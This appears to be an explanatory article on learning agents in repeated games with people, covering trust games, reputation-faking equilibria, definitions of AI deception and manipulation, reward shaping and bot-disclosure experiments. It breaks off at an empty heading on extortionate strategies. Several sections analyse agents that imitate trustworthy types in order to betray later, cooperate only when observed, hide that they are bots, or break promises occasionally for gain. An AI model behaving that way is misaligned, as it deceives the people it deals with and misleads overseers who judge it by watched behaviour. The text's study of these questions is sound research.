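# Strategic behaviour and manipulation by learning agents in repeated games with humans

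## Why a self-interested agent cooperates, and when that becomes manipulation

In a repeated game, the same players play many times and can react to what happened before. Economists and biologists have long used these games to study how cooperation can last between self-interested parties. Computer scientists also use them to study learning agents, which are programs whose behaviour changes in training to increase a numerical reward. Such an agent often has a reason to cooperate with a person it will meet again, because the person's future cooperation brings it more reward. The prospect of future reward can also favour building up someone's trust in order to exploit it later. Game theory describes fairly exactly when each happens. It is less settled whether to call the result manipulation, and existing definitions do not all agree.

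### Two games and the value of a future

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Common payoffs are the following, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the partner does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A social dilemma is a game like this, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

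In the trust game, only one player is tempted to betray the other. An investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor sends 10 and the experimenter triples it, the trustee can return 15, which leaves both better off, or keep all 30. Theorists often simplify the game so that the investor either trusts or doesn't, and a trusted trustee either honours that trust or betrays it. In a single round, a purely selfish trustee betrays, so an investor who foresees this sends nothing.

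Repetition changes the calculation. Suppose that honouring trust earns the trustee 1 in every round, while betrayal earns 2 once and nothing afterwards, because the investor never trusts again. Suppose also that later payoffs count for less than present ones. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much less: a payoff one round away counts for γ times its face value, a payoff two rounds away for γ², and so on. Honouring trust for ever is then worth

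1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

and this is at least 2 exactly when γ is at least 1/2. At γ = 0.9 honesty is worth 10 and betrayal 2. At γ = 0.4 honesty is worth about 1.7, and betrayal wins. The investor's welfare appears nowhere in the calculation.

The discount factor γ can represent the chance of another meeting instead of impatience. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod and Hamilton, 1981) assumes that the number of meetings is not fixed in advance and that the same two individuals will meet again with some probability *w*. This probability weights future payoffs in the sum just as γ does.

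In the prisoner's dilemma, the threshold depends on how the partner responds. Against a partner who cooperates until the first defection and never again, steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ) and defection is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ), so the threshold is again γ ≥ 1/2. The threshold is higher against tit-for-tat, a more forgiving strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player can alternate between defecting and cooperating against it and collect 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Steady cooperation is worth at least as much only when γ ≥ 2/3. Tit-for-tat is the standard example of reciprocity, which means answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection.

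Reinforcement learning trains a program on this kind of sum. At each step the agent observes a state (in a repeated game, perhaps the last few moves), takes an action and receives a reward. Over many games training shifts its policy, the rule that leads from states to actions, towards whatever brings the largest total. Q-learning is one of the simpler methods. The agent keeps a table of values Q(s, a), each an estimate of the total reward that follows from action *a* in state *s*, and after every round it updates the entry it has just used. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, give the update in this form:

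Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the state that follows, the maximum runs over the actions *a′* available in that state, and α is the learning rate, which sets how fast new experience overwrites old. The designer now chooses the discount factor, γ. In simulations that Zheng and colleagues review, two Q-learners played a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Cooperation was high when both retained past experience (a small α) and gave the future a large weight (a large γ). With a small α and a small γ, they still cooperated, but less.

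The formula accounts for the partner only through *r* and *s′*. It has no term for the partner's payoff or the accuracy of the partner's expectations unless the designer adds one. Adding such terms to steer what an agent learns is called reward shaping.

### What a known last round does

All of this depends on there always being a possible next round. Suppose instead that both players know the game has exactly ten rounds. In round ten there is no future to protect, so a selfish player defects. Both players can foresee this, so nothing they do in round nine can change round ten, and they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, described the outcome as "clearly and dramatically inefficient"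 and found it hard to reconcile with many experiments, in which players commonly cooperate for some time and earn more than the theory predicts.

The argument also requires common knowledge of the number of rounds, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from that condition is enough to make cooperation possible.

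A learning agent can learn to betray in the last round without reasoning about any of this. If its state includes the round number, the term for future reward is zero in the final round, so its table comes to give betrayal a higher value (2) than honouring trust (1) in that round. Later updates carry that value back to the round before. How far cooperation unravels depends on the partners the agent trained with. If they keep trusting it in the early rounds even though a betrayal is coming, the agent should learn to honour trust for exactly as long as doing so increases its total reward.

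### A reputation worth faking

Kreps and colleagues explained cooperation in finite games by assuming that one player sees a small chance that the other is not selfish and can only play tit-for-tat. A selfish player then gains by imitating that type. The partner's estimate of that chance serves as the player's reputation, meaning what others expect of the player given its record.

A two-round trust game without discounting shows how this works. The investor gets +1 if the trustee honours the trust and −1 if the trustee betrays it. A selfish trustee gets 1 for honouring it and 2 for betraying it. Both get 0 if the investor doesn't trust the trustee. The investor thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the trustee is committed to honesty and will always honour trust.

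In the last round, a selfish trustee always betrays. An investor who assigns probability μ to the trustee being the committed type expects μ − (1 − μ) = 2μ − 1 from trusting, so trusting is worthwhile only if μ is at least 1/2. If μ is still at the opening estimate of 0.3, trusting in the last round is not worthwhile.

Let *h* be the probability that a selfish trustee honours the first round. *h* cannot be 1, because then every trustee would honour that round and the investor would learn nothing from it. The investor's estimate would stay at 0.3, the investor would not invest in the last round, and the selfish trustee would earn 1 instead of the 2 from betrayal. *h* cannot be 0 either, because then only committed trustees would honour the first round, the investor would trust anyone who did, and a selfish trustee could earn 1 + 2 = 3 by imitating a committed one. So in equilibrium a selfish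 trustee must sometimes honour and sometimes betray, which it will do only if both choices have the same expected payoff.

Suppose the investor trusts again with probability *p* after an honoured first round. A self-interested trustee who betrays at once earns 2 in total, since the investor then knows the trustee's type. Honouring earns 1 now and 2*p* later, so the trustee is indifferent when 2 = 1 + 2*p*, or *p* = 1/2. The investor will also mix only when indifferent, which requires a belief of 1/2, after the first round is honoured, that the trustee is the trustworthy type. If a self-interested trustee honours with probability *h*, Bayes' rule gives that belief as 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7*h*), which equals 1/2 when 0.7*h* = 0.3, so *h* = 3/7.

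In an illustrative set of a hundred such matches, thirty trustees are committed and seventy are selfish. In the first round, all thirty committed trustees and thirty of the selfish ones honour the trust, while the other forty betray it. The investors gain 20 points overall, so they were right to trust at the start. They now face sixty trustees with clean records, half of them selfish, and trust thirty of the sixty again. On average, fifteen of those thirty betray them. The committed trustees average 1.5 points, compared with 2 for the selfish ones, because investors cannot tell the committed trustees from their imitators.

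If the game has one more round at the start, the selfish trustee is certain to honour trust in that round, because doing so earns 1 and preserves future play worth 2. With *k* rounds to go, the investor will start trusting if they initially put the probability that the trustee is trustworthy at just (1/2)^*k*, which is about one in a thousand for ten rounds. The selfish trustee therefore imitates a trustworthy one perfectly in the early rounds, but the imitation breaks down towards the end.

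Kreps and colleagues showed that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and the probability of the tit-for-tat type, but not on the length of the game. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a one-in-ten chance of a tit-for-tat player, their formula implies that the selfish player imitates tit-for-tat whenever more than 62 rounds remain. They noted that such bounds are loose, so in practice the imitation may last longer. They also found that defection throughout is again the only equilibrium if the only uncertainty is about how much one of the two players enjoys mutual cooperation in a single round.

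Experiments with people give the theory mixed support. In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) had volunteers play a lending game very like the trust game above. Each sequence ran for eight rounds, and the experimenters gave a small share of borrowers payoffs that made repaying the better choice. Play roughly matched the model's predictions. The departures were consistent with lenders having a "homemade prior" of their own, a belief that there was about a 17 per cent chance that borrowers would cooperate even when it was not in their interest. Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and judged it a good predictor.

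The theory was less accurate about the effect of changing payoffs. In equilibrium, each player's mixing keeps the *other* player indifferent. If betrayal in the two-round game paid 3 instead of 2, the investor would have to trust again with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2, so a stronger temptation to betray goes with more trust. Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, changed the borrowers' payoffs in a version of the lending game and found that players responded systematically in the opposite direction to the prediction. Homemade priors could not explain this response. People do build and reward reputations, but an agent that learns from real partners may learn a different pattern of honesty from the one the theory predicts.

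### Deception without stated intentions

The selfish trustee in the example makes no statements, but it changes the investor's expectations by honouring their trust in one round. The everyday notion of deceit depends on what the deceiver intended, and a trained policy has no stated intentions. Researchers have either inferred intention from behaviour or defined deceit without it.

Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt (2023) define deception using behavioural tests for belief and intention. As Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule restate the definition in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), an agent S deceives a target T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes the proposition, the proposition is false, and S does not believe it. An agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed it to be true and would act differently had it observed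 it to be false. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, meaning that the alternative policy would be at least as good if the outcome were already guaranteed.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, illustrate the tests with a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The attacker can't see which, and benefits from attacking only if the defender is weak. The defender gets 2 for avoiding attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which for a weak defender is retreating. In equilibrium the attacker attacks only defenders who retreat, so a weak defender gets 2 by standing its ground and would get only 1 by retreating. If the attacker had promised not to attack either way, the weak defender would have retreated and got 3, so its reason for standing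 its ground was to avoid attack. The attacker treats it as it would a strong defender, so the weak defender has deceived it.

The selfish trustee who honours round one and then wins trust in round two meets the same conditions. The investor acts as though the trustee were committed, and would have stayed out had it known the trustee was selfish. The trustee's last move shows that it does not act as a committed type. If round-two trust were guaranteed, it would betray in both rounds and earn 4 points, rather than honour first and earn 3. The investor in the example gives only even odds that the trustee is honest, which makes it awkward to say that it believes so. Under the behavioural test, however, deciding to trust counts as believing, even with doubts.

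*AI Deception* (2025), a survey by a large international team, gives the best-developed account of deception that leaves out intention. It defines a signal as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief at odds with the signaller's own and acts reasonably on it, and the action actually or potentially benefits the signaller. Deception that goes on over many steps is "sustained deception", a concept that suits repeated games well. An honoured round can serve as the signal. To separate deception from error, the survey's tests are whether the signal becomes more likely as it becomes more useful, whether it recurs in similar situations, and whether it changes what the receiver does. The definition still refers to the signaller's belief, however, so if an agent reports none, someone has to infer it from behaviour, much as Ward and colleagues do.

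Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) accepts that this widely used definition helps classify risks, since it does not require the system to have beliefs or goals. But the paper objects that the definition groups together a system that repeats a falsehood because its training data favoured it and a system that selects the falsehood *because* it misleads.

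The nearest version of that distinction for game-playing agents comes from the study of animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) separates conditioned deception, a learned response that happened to be rewarded, from tactical deception, in which the deceiver has a belief about how the target will react and would act differently if that belief changed. Either kind might lead a trustee to honour the investor's trust in early rounds. One could check which by pairing the trustee with an investor who trusts in every round regardless of what it does. If a tactical trustee can recognise such an investor, it should start betraying at once, while a conditioned one should carry on as before. A trustee that carries on would be hard to interpret, though, because training may have selected the habit for its effect on investors even if the finished policy cannot adjust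 within a match.

### Manipulation, and where honest reciprocity falls

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as a special case of manipulation, since a manipulator can use true statements or no statements at all. The paper describes four axes along which definitions of manipulation vary (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) but does not settle on one definition.

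An agent has an incentive to influence a person when doing so would raise its reward in training. In a causal diagram, a path then runs from the agent's action through the person's beliefs or choices to the reward. The agent may not act on this incentive, but a longer horizon (the number of future rounds it takes into account) gives it more opportunities to. Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident of exploration, without making any claim about a mind. They would look for intent by checking whether a system adapts to keep its influence when circumstances change. They acknowledge that there is no consensus on how to measure it, and that several formal definitions require access to a world model, which many reinforcement learning agents do not have in readable form.

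Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. Influence that the person knows about is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they do not.

Harm is the hardest of the four to define, as the two-round game shows. One proposal is that an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. A selfish trustee who honours round one leaves the investor with +1 and then, half the time, −1, for an average total of +0.5. Betraying immediately would have left the investor with −1. By that test, building trust benefited the investor and only the later betrayal did harm. But the selfish trustee's play as a whole left the investor worse off than an honest trustee's would have.

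Other definitions weight the axes differently. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user. That fits a chatbot with an undisclosed sponsor better than a trust game, where any investor can guess that the trustee is after points. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques does not require intention. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains that the ban covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. The ban applies only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely.

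For a learning agent in a repeated game, deception can workably be defined as causing a false belief because that belief is useful, and manipulation as covertly steering someone's choices in a way the agent is rewarded for. Exploitation means gaining at a partner's expense by using a regularity in how the partner responds, and it can occur without deception or manipulation. For example, an agent using an extortionate strategy can take the larger share from a partner who fully understands the strategy.

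Honest reciprocity can involve the same incentive and intent as manipulation. The trustee with γ = 0.9 honours trust in every round of an open-ended game because that is worth 10 and betrayal is worth 2. Like the impostor, it has an incentive to influence the investor and intends to do so, since it honours trust in order to receive more. But the investor correctly expects the next round to go well. The investor may also wrongly believe that the trustee is kind. Under the behavioural test, this is not a relevant false belief as long as the investor would keep trusting after learning the truth, and there is good reason to keep trusting a patient trustee in an open-ended game. Once a last round is announced, however, whether trusting the trustee is safe depends on whether it is kind or only patient. An agent that profits from the investor's mistake about this has moved from reciprocity into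 deception, even though its moves up to that point are unchanged.

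## Agents that learn to cooperate for their own gain

A patient trustee honours trust because doing so earns more in the long run than betrayal. A learning agent has to discover this by trial and error, often with a partner that is also learning. Simulations show that self-interest alone can lead agents to cooperate, under fairly narrow conditions and after a very long time. To get cooperation in harder games, or with people who will play only a few dozen rounds, designers have added social terms to the reward or supplied ready-made strategies. These additions make it harder to tell how much of the cooperation the agent learned because it was profitable.

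### Two Q-learners in the trust game

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding trust*, had two Q-learners play the trust game, swapping the roles of investor and trustee every round. The investor starts with 1 unit and either keeps it, which leaves the trustee with nothing, or sends it, which triples it to 3. The trustee then either returns half, so that both end the round with 1.5, or keeps all 3, which leaves the investor with nothing. Each agent has a separate Q-table for each role, and its state is the pair of moves from the previous round. It moves at random 1% of the time to keep exploring.

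Which move the Q-learning update favours depends on the discount factor, γ. Suppose a trustee's best entry is 10 in the state after an honoured round and 5 in the state after a betrayal. With γ = 0.9, the update moves the entry for honouring trust towards 1.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.5 and the entry for betrayal towards 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5, so honouring trust has the higher target. With γ = 0.1, the targets are 2.5 and 3.5, so betrayal has the higher one.

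The learning rate, α, also matters because when it is high, one unusual round can overturn what an agent has learned. For example, if the entry for betrayal is 10 and γ = 0.9, a single betrayal would lower it to 9.75 when α = 0.1 but to 7.75 when α = 0.9.

Zheng and colleagues varied α and γ across their full ranges. Agents mostly trusted as investors and reciprocated as trustees only when α was small and γ was large, the combination that also favoured cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, trust failed to develop.

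Even with favourable settings (α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9), cooperation declined at first. Betrayal paid well in the early rounds, so trustees learned to betray, and investors who lost money learned to keep it. After about a hundred rounds, investors were sending so little that betrayal had lost its advantage. Trustees began to reciprocate, investors began to send money to trustees who had done so, and each change made the other more profitable. In the end the trustee reciprocated in every state and the investor trusted only after a round in which the trustee had chosen to reciprocate, although no one had programmed either agent to behave this way.

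Trust also depended on both players' payoffs. When Zheng and colleagues varied the multiplier and the share that the trustee returned, trust appeared only if the investor at least broke even. It disappeared if the trustee had to return more than about 80 per cent, and it was strongest when the trustee could keep at least half. Trust also fell as moves became more random.

The trustee's honesty depends on the investor reacting to how much it returns. In *Towards Machines that Trust*, Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023) trained only the investor and paired it with a simulated trustee that followed a fixed rule. The investor learned to send everything when the expected return per unit sent was above 1 and nothing when it was below 1. For example, if the trustee returned half of the tripled money half of the time, the expected return was 0.75 and the investor stopped sending. Because the trustee's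 rule was fixed, the investor could not make it more honest, whereas Zheng and colleagues' investors made honesty profitable by withholding money after a betrayal.

These results come entirely from simulations, and the Q-tables settled only after about a million rounds. The results show that two selfish learners can develop trust without any added motive, but they are much weaker evidence that an agent would do so in the time a person is willing to play.

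### Changing the reward

Reward shaping adds a term to an agent's reward. Depending on its form, this term can speed up learning without changing what is best for the agent, or it can change what is best.

In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*, the designer adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Over a whole game, nearly all these additions cancel. The positive part of one step's addition, once discounted, exactly offsets the negative part of the next. All that remains is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, as long as the potential is zero wherever the game ends (or, in an endless game, stays within fixed bounds). Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy is still the best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in *Policy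 Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999).

For the impatient trustee from the previous section, with γ = 0.4, honouring trust for ever was worth about 1.67 and immediate betrayal 2. Let the potential be 1 while the investor still trusts the trustee and 0 afterwards. Each honoured round then adds 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, for a discounted total of −0.6/(1 − 0.4) = −1. Betrayal adds −1 at once and nothing later. Honouring trust is now worth about 0.67 and betrayal 1, so betrayal is still better by the same margin.

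Suppose the designer instead adds a flat bonus of 0.5 to the trustee's reward for every honoured round. Honesty is then worth 1.5/(1 − 0.4) = 2.5, and betrayal is still worth 2. This trustee will learn to be honest, but only because the designer has changed what it is maximising.

Most social rewards that researchers use to produce cooperation work like the flat bonus. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews several that have worked in Clean Up, a simple video game in which players share a river and an orchard. One penalises an agent for earning much more than the others on average. Another rewards it for strongly influencing what the others do next. Hughes and colleagues call such terms "mathematically equivalent to shaping", which is true in the broad sense that they are added to a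 reward. But they do not generally cancel out over a game, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply to them.

Self-interest would not necessarily preserve these motives either. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which agents' motives could evolve over many generations. Altruistic motives did not evolve when an agent's fitness depended only on its own reward, but they could evolve when group members' fitness was linked.

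### Reputation in Clean Up

McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, used the game Clean Up to compare people with agents that had an added reward for reputation. Five players move around a small grid and score by collecting apples in an orchard. Pollution builds up in a river, which slows and eventually stops apple growth. Anyone can leave the orchard to clean the river, which helps the whole group but takes time away from picking. Players can also give up a little of their own score to fine one another.

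In human groups where all five players did a substantial amount of cleaning, they collected 372 apples each on average. A lone free-rider among four cleaners collected 466. When nobody did much cleaning, players collected 110 each, but a lone cleaner among four free-riders collected 150. As in any social dilemma, a player in a hard-working group therefore collects more apples by free-riding. But unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partners all free-ride does better by cleaning.

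The agents' reward was the points they earned plus a reputation term that was never positive:

−a · max(c̄ − c, 0) − b · max(c − c̄, 0).

Here *c* is the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is its estimate of the group's average. The first part penalises an agent for doing less than average, and the second penalises it for doing more while others take advantage. McKee and colleagues drew *a* from between 2.4 and 3.0 and *b* from between 0.16 and 0.20, so the penalty for falling behind was about fifteen times the penalty for getting ahead by the same amount. Credit for cleaning faded by 3 per cent per step, so it halved about every 23 steps in an episode of 1,000.

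McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents for each of two conditions, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and tested them in groups of five. In the identifiable condition, each agent received a running measure of every group member's cleaning. In the anonymous condition, according to the 2021 account, each agent received this measure only for agents within nine spaces. Hughes and colleagues present the same experiment with a revised interpretation, but they describe the information in the anonymous condition as corrupted by noise.

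The 120 human participants, from a university pool in London, also played in groups of five, never with the agents. Each group played seven two-minute episodes in each condition, and half the groups started with the anonymous condition. When players were identifiable, each had a distinct colour and a bar on the screen showed everyone's recent cleaning. When they were anonymous, the other four players looked alike and each participant saw only their own recent cleaning. Participants earned half a penny per point.

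| Average per group | Identifiable | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents:** points | 604 | 339 |
| **Agents:** steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 |
| **Agents:** turn-taking score (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| **People:** points | 1,227 | 982 |
| **People:** steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 |
| **People:** turn-taking score (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The agents' scores are not directly comparable with people's, because the two versions of the game differed in length and in how fast apples grew. Within each version, groups cleaned more and earned more when players were identifiable. They also took turns at the river more often and divided it into territories less.

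The effect was much larger for agents, which earned 78 per cent more when identifiable, than for people, who earned 25 per cent more. Anonymous human groups still did 85 per cent as much cleaning as identifiable ones, although Hughes and colleagues write that anonymity "destroys" human cooperation. Among people, the difference in turn-taking was statistically clear but small.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that both people and agents took turns because turn-taking is easier to discover than territories. A player in the orchard can see someone leave the river and notice soon afterwards that fewer apples are growing. The fading measure of recent cleaning may also have contributed, since both people and agents had it and it would have prompted anyone who had not cleaned for a while to go back to the river.

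Self-interest in the ordinary sense explains little of the agents' behaviour. Most learning agents without an added social reward never learn to cooperate in Clean Up. One theory of human generosity holds that a good reputation benefits people because others seek out generous partners and try to keep them. But these agents could not choose their partners, so a good reputation did not bring them better ones. Instead, the designers rewarded them directly for having a good reputation, and the agents learned for themselves how and when to clean.

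Hughes and colleagues point out that by the end of training the reputation penalty was small compared with the reward from apples. They conclude that the agents had no pure taste for altruism and that the penalty mainly helped them discover cleaning. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the small penalty is weak evidence for the second, because agents that kept cleaning to avoid the penalty would also incur little of it. Researchers could test this by removing the penalty and continuing training to see whether the agents keep cleaning.

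### S# and the value of talk

A program that learns to cooperate with people cannot spend a million rounds learning from scratch. In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) therefore started with S++, an algorithm that computes a set of strategies, called experts, from the game's payoffs and learns which of them to follow. Some experts offer the partner a particular division of the gains and punish any departure from it, while others follow such a plan without punishing. One secures the highest payoff it can guarantee whatever the partner does, and another uses reinforcement learning to find a response to the partner.

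S++ chooses between experts by means of an aspiration level, *A*, which represents the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable. It estimates the most that each expert could earn and rules out those that could not reach *A*. It then picks one of the rest by a satisficing rule, which broadly means staying with a strategy that is paying well enough and otherwise trying another. After following the chosen expert for *m* rounds and earning an average of *R*, it updates its aspiration level:

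A ← λᵐA + (1 − λᵐ)R,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1.

In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the program's aspiration, *A*, starts at 4. The program could average 4 by getting its partner to accept a plan in which the program defects every other round and the partner always cooperates. Steady mutual cooperation yields 3, so S++ rules it out. If the partner resists and the program averages 1 over five rounds, then with λ = 0.9 its aspiration falls to about 2.8, and mutual cooperation becomes an option.

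Crandall and colleagues saw a similar pattern in simulations of Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way. Two copies of S++ began by trying to bully each other and switched to playing fairly when that failed. When S++ met a weaker learner that could be taught to give in, it kept bullying that learner. It gave in to a program that always bullied. S++ cooperates when cooperation is the best it can get from a particular partner, and it gives less to partners who will accept less.

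This made S++ very successful against other programs. Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms across 144 types of simple two-player game, and S++ came first or second on all six of their measures. It was less impressive with people. In *Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014), 58 people played four games of at least 50 rounds without knowing who or what their partners were. S++ earned about as much against people as other people did. However, in an experiment of the same design, Crandall and colleagues found that people and S++ reached mutual cooperation in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds, and that pairs of people also failed to cooperate consistently. They counted a round as mutually cooperative when both players followed the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two players' gains over what each could guarantee alone.

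S# adds cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that do not directly affect payoffs. Before each round, both players can choose messages from a fixed list. S# considers only experts whose plans fit its partner's latest proposal. If none of those experts could meet its aspiration level, it ignores the proposal. S# also sends messages that match the expert it is following, such as an offer, an agreement, a threat or an explanation.

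In the final experiment, 66 people played three repeated games with each other or with S#, through an interface that hid the partner's identity. Neither kind of pair cooperated often without messages, but messages doubled the share of mutually cooperative rounds for both kinds. People rated S# about as highly as they rated human partners for intelligence and clarity of intention, and judged it to be human about as often. S# sent more threats and hostile messages and less praise than people did.

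Pairs of S# programs cooperated more than any other pairs. Crandall and colleagues attributed this to loyalty and honesty. Many people defected after a run of mutual cooperation, which nearly always lowered their own payoffs, and many broke promises. S# rarely defected after mutual cooperation and usually carried out the plans it proposed. The researchers estimated that human pairs would have done almost as well as S# pairs if people had been equally loyal and honest. This estimate assumes that people would otherwise have played the same way, which is unlikely because people respond to whether their partners keep promises.

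S# is loyal and honest for different reasons. It is loyal because its rule for choosing experts tends to keep a plan that is scoring well enough. Its honesty comes from the way Crandall and colleagues tied its messages to its plans. Each message comes from a script attached to the current expert, so S# cannot separately learn that a false promise might benefit it. A program rewarded in training for the effects of its messages could learn this.

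### What happens when people know

People in the S# experiment did not know whether they were playing with a program, and knowing this can change how much people cooperate. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, gave participants in a repeated prisoner's dilemma true or false information about whether their partner was a person or a bot. Bots drew more cooperation than human partners did, but the advantage disappeared when participants knew that they were playing with a bot. This bias persisted even though participants saw the bots behaving cooperatively over time.

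This creates a dilemma for anyone deploying such a program. *Human-Machine Interactions*, a press release about the study from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, gives the example of a help desk that might solve problems faster if its bots could pass as human. In the prisoner's dilemma, hiding that a player is a bot can benefit the person being misled, because mutual cooperation gives both players a higher payoff than mutual defection.

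Concealing the program's identity is still deception by the behavioural test from the previous section, at least if the program or its designer does so in order to get more cooperation. The participant acts as though the partner were human and would act differently on learning the truth. Concealment produces a gain only because of that false belief, and the participant cannot decide whether the gain is worth the deception. The data ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, speaking to Nature Middle East (2019), hoped that society would "default to a right to know in most situations", or at least wherever an interaction could cause material or psychological harm. Mittelstadt also warned that contact with other people has benefits that are hard to measure and easy to lose in the pursuit of efficiency.

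Some of the reluctance to cooperate with bots may be reasonable, because taking points from a program hurts nobody if no one receives its winnings. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, tested this with 1,198 people, who reciprocated substantially more with a machine when they knew that a person would receive its earnings than when they knew that no one would. A program that discloses that it is a machine might therefore recover some cooperation by also disclosing who receives its earnings.

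More recent work suggests that the drop in cooperation after disclosure also depends on how the program behaves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had 1,152 people play prisoner's dilemmas after exchanging messages with either a person or an agent built on a large language model. In the main experiment, participants knew which they were dealing with. The experimenters gave each agent a selfish, cooperative or "fair" persona. The fair persona balanced its own interest against the common interest, with a slight preference for its own. People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with the agents that always cooperated, and even less with the selfish ones.

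The fair agents occasionally agreed to cooperate and then defected, but participants rated them as more trustworthy than human partners. Across all the agents, human cooperation was highest when the agent broke a small share of its promises. This does not prove that broken promises help, because the personas also differed in what they wrote and how often they cooperated. Part of the reason is probably that some people take advantage of a partner who never defects. Participants paired with the cooperative agents were divided over whether others would exploit them or reciprocate.

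Wang and colleagues' agents did not learn their strategies from play, and participants met a new partner every round, so no agent could build a reputation of its own with anyone. But the result suggests that an agent that does learn might come to betray people occasionally. If doing so reduces people's trust only slightly, an agent trained only on its own payoff has a reason to do it, and disclosing its identity would not remove that reason.

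### Cooperation that depends on being seen

People and agents in Clean Up both did less for the group when they were anonymous, which suggests that they cleaned partly for the sake of appearances. Their cleaning can still count as cooperation, since a clean river benefits the group equally whatever the cleaner's motive, and reciprocity always depends on some kind of observation. A tit-for-tat player must see its partner's last move, and the investors in *Decoding trust* could make honesty profitable only because they could see whether the trustee had been honest. Ruling out cooperation that depends on being observed would rule out most of the cooperation that repeated games can explain, and much ordinary human decency.

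An agent's motive for cooperating matters when circumstances change, as they did for the patient trustee once a last round was announced, and as they do here when nobody can check a round. A partner who knows that an agent cooperates only when observed can monitor it or limit what is at stake. Asking whether the partner understands what the cooperation depends on therefore seems more useful than asking whether the cooperation is genuine.

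McKee and colleagues' experiment cannot show what their agents' cooperation depended on, because they trained and tested each population of agents in a single condition. The anonymous agents learned to clean less during training, rather than cutting back after they became anonymous. Only the human groups played in both conditions.

The reputation penalty also depends on what an agent can see of the others, not on whether they can see it. An agent that the others couldn't see would receive the same penalty for falling behind, as long as it could observe their cleaning. The formula could just as well describe an agent that follows a group norm. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms might produce the same pattern. One way to distinguish them would be to hide an agent's record from the others while still letting it see theirs.

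The human experiment has a similar ambiguity. Anonymity hid each player's record from the group, but it also removed the bars showing how much the others had been cleaning, which people could have used just to coordinate. Participants did report more concern about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable, averaging 4.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 1.8 when they were anonymous. Reputation therefore probably accounts for some of the extra cleaning, but the experiment does not show how much.

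## Extortionate strategies against human players

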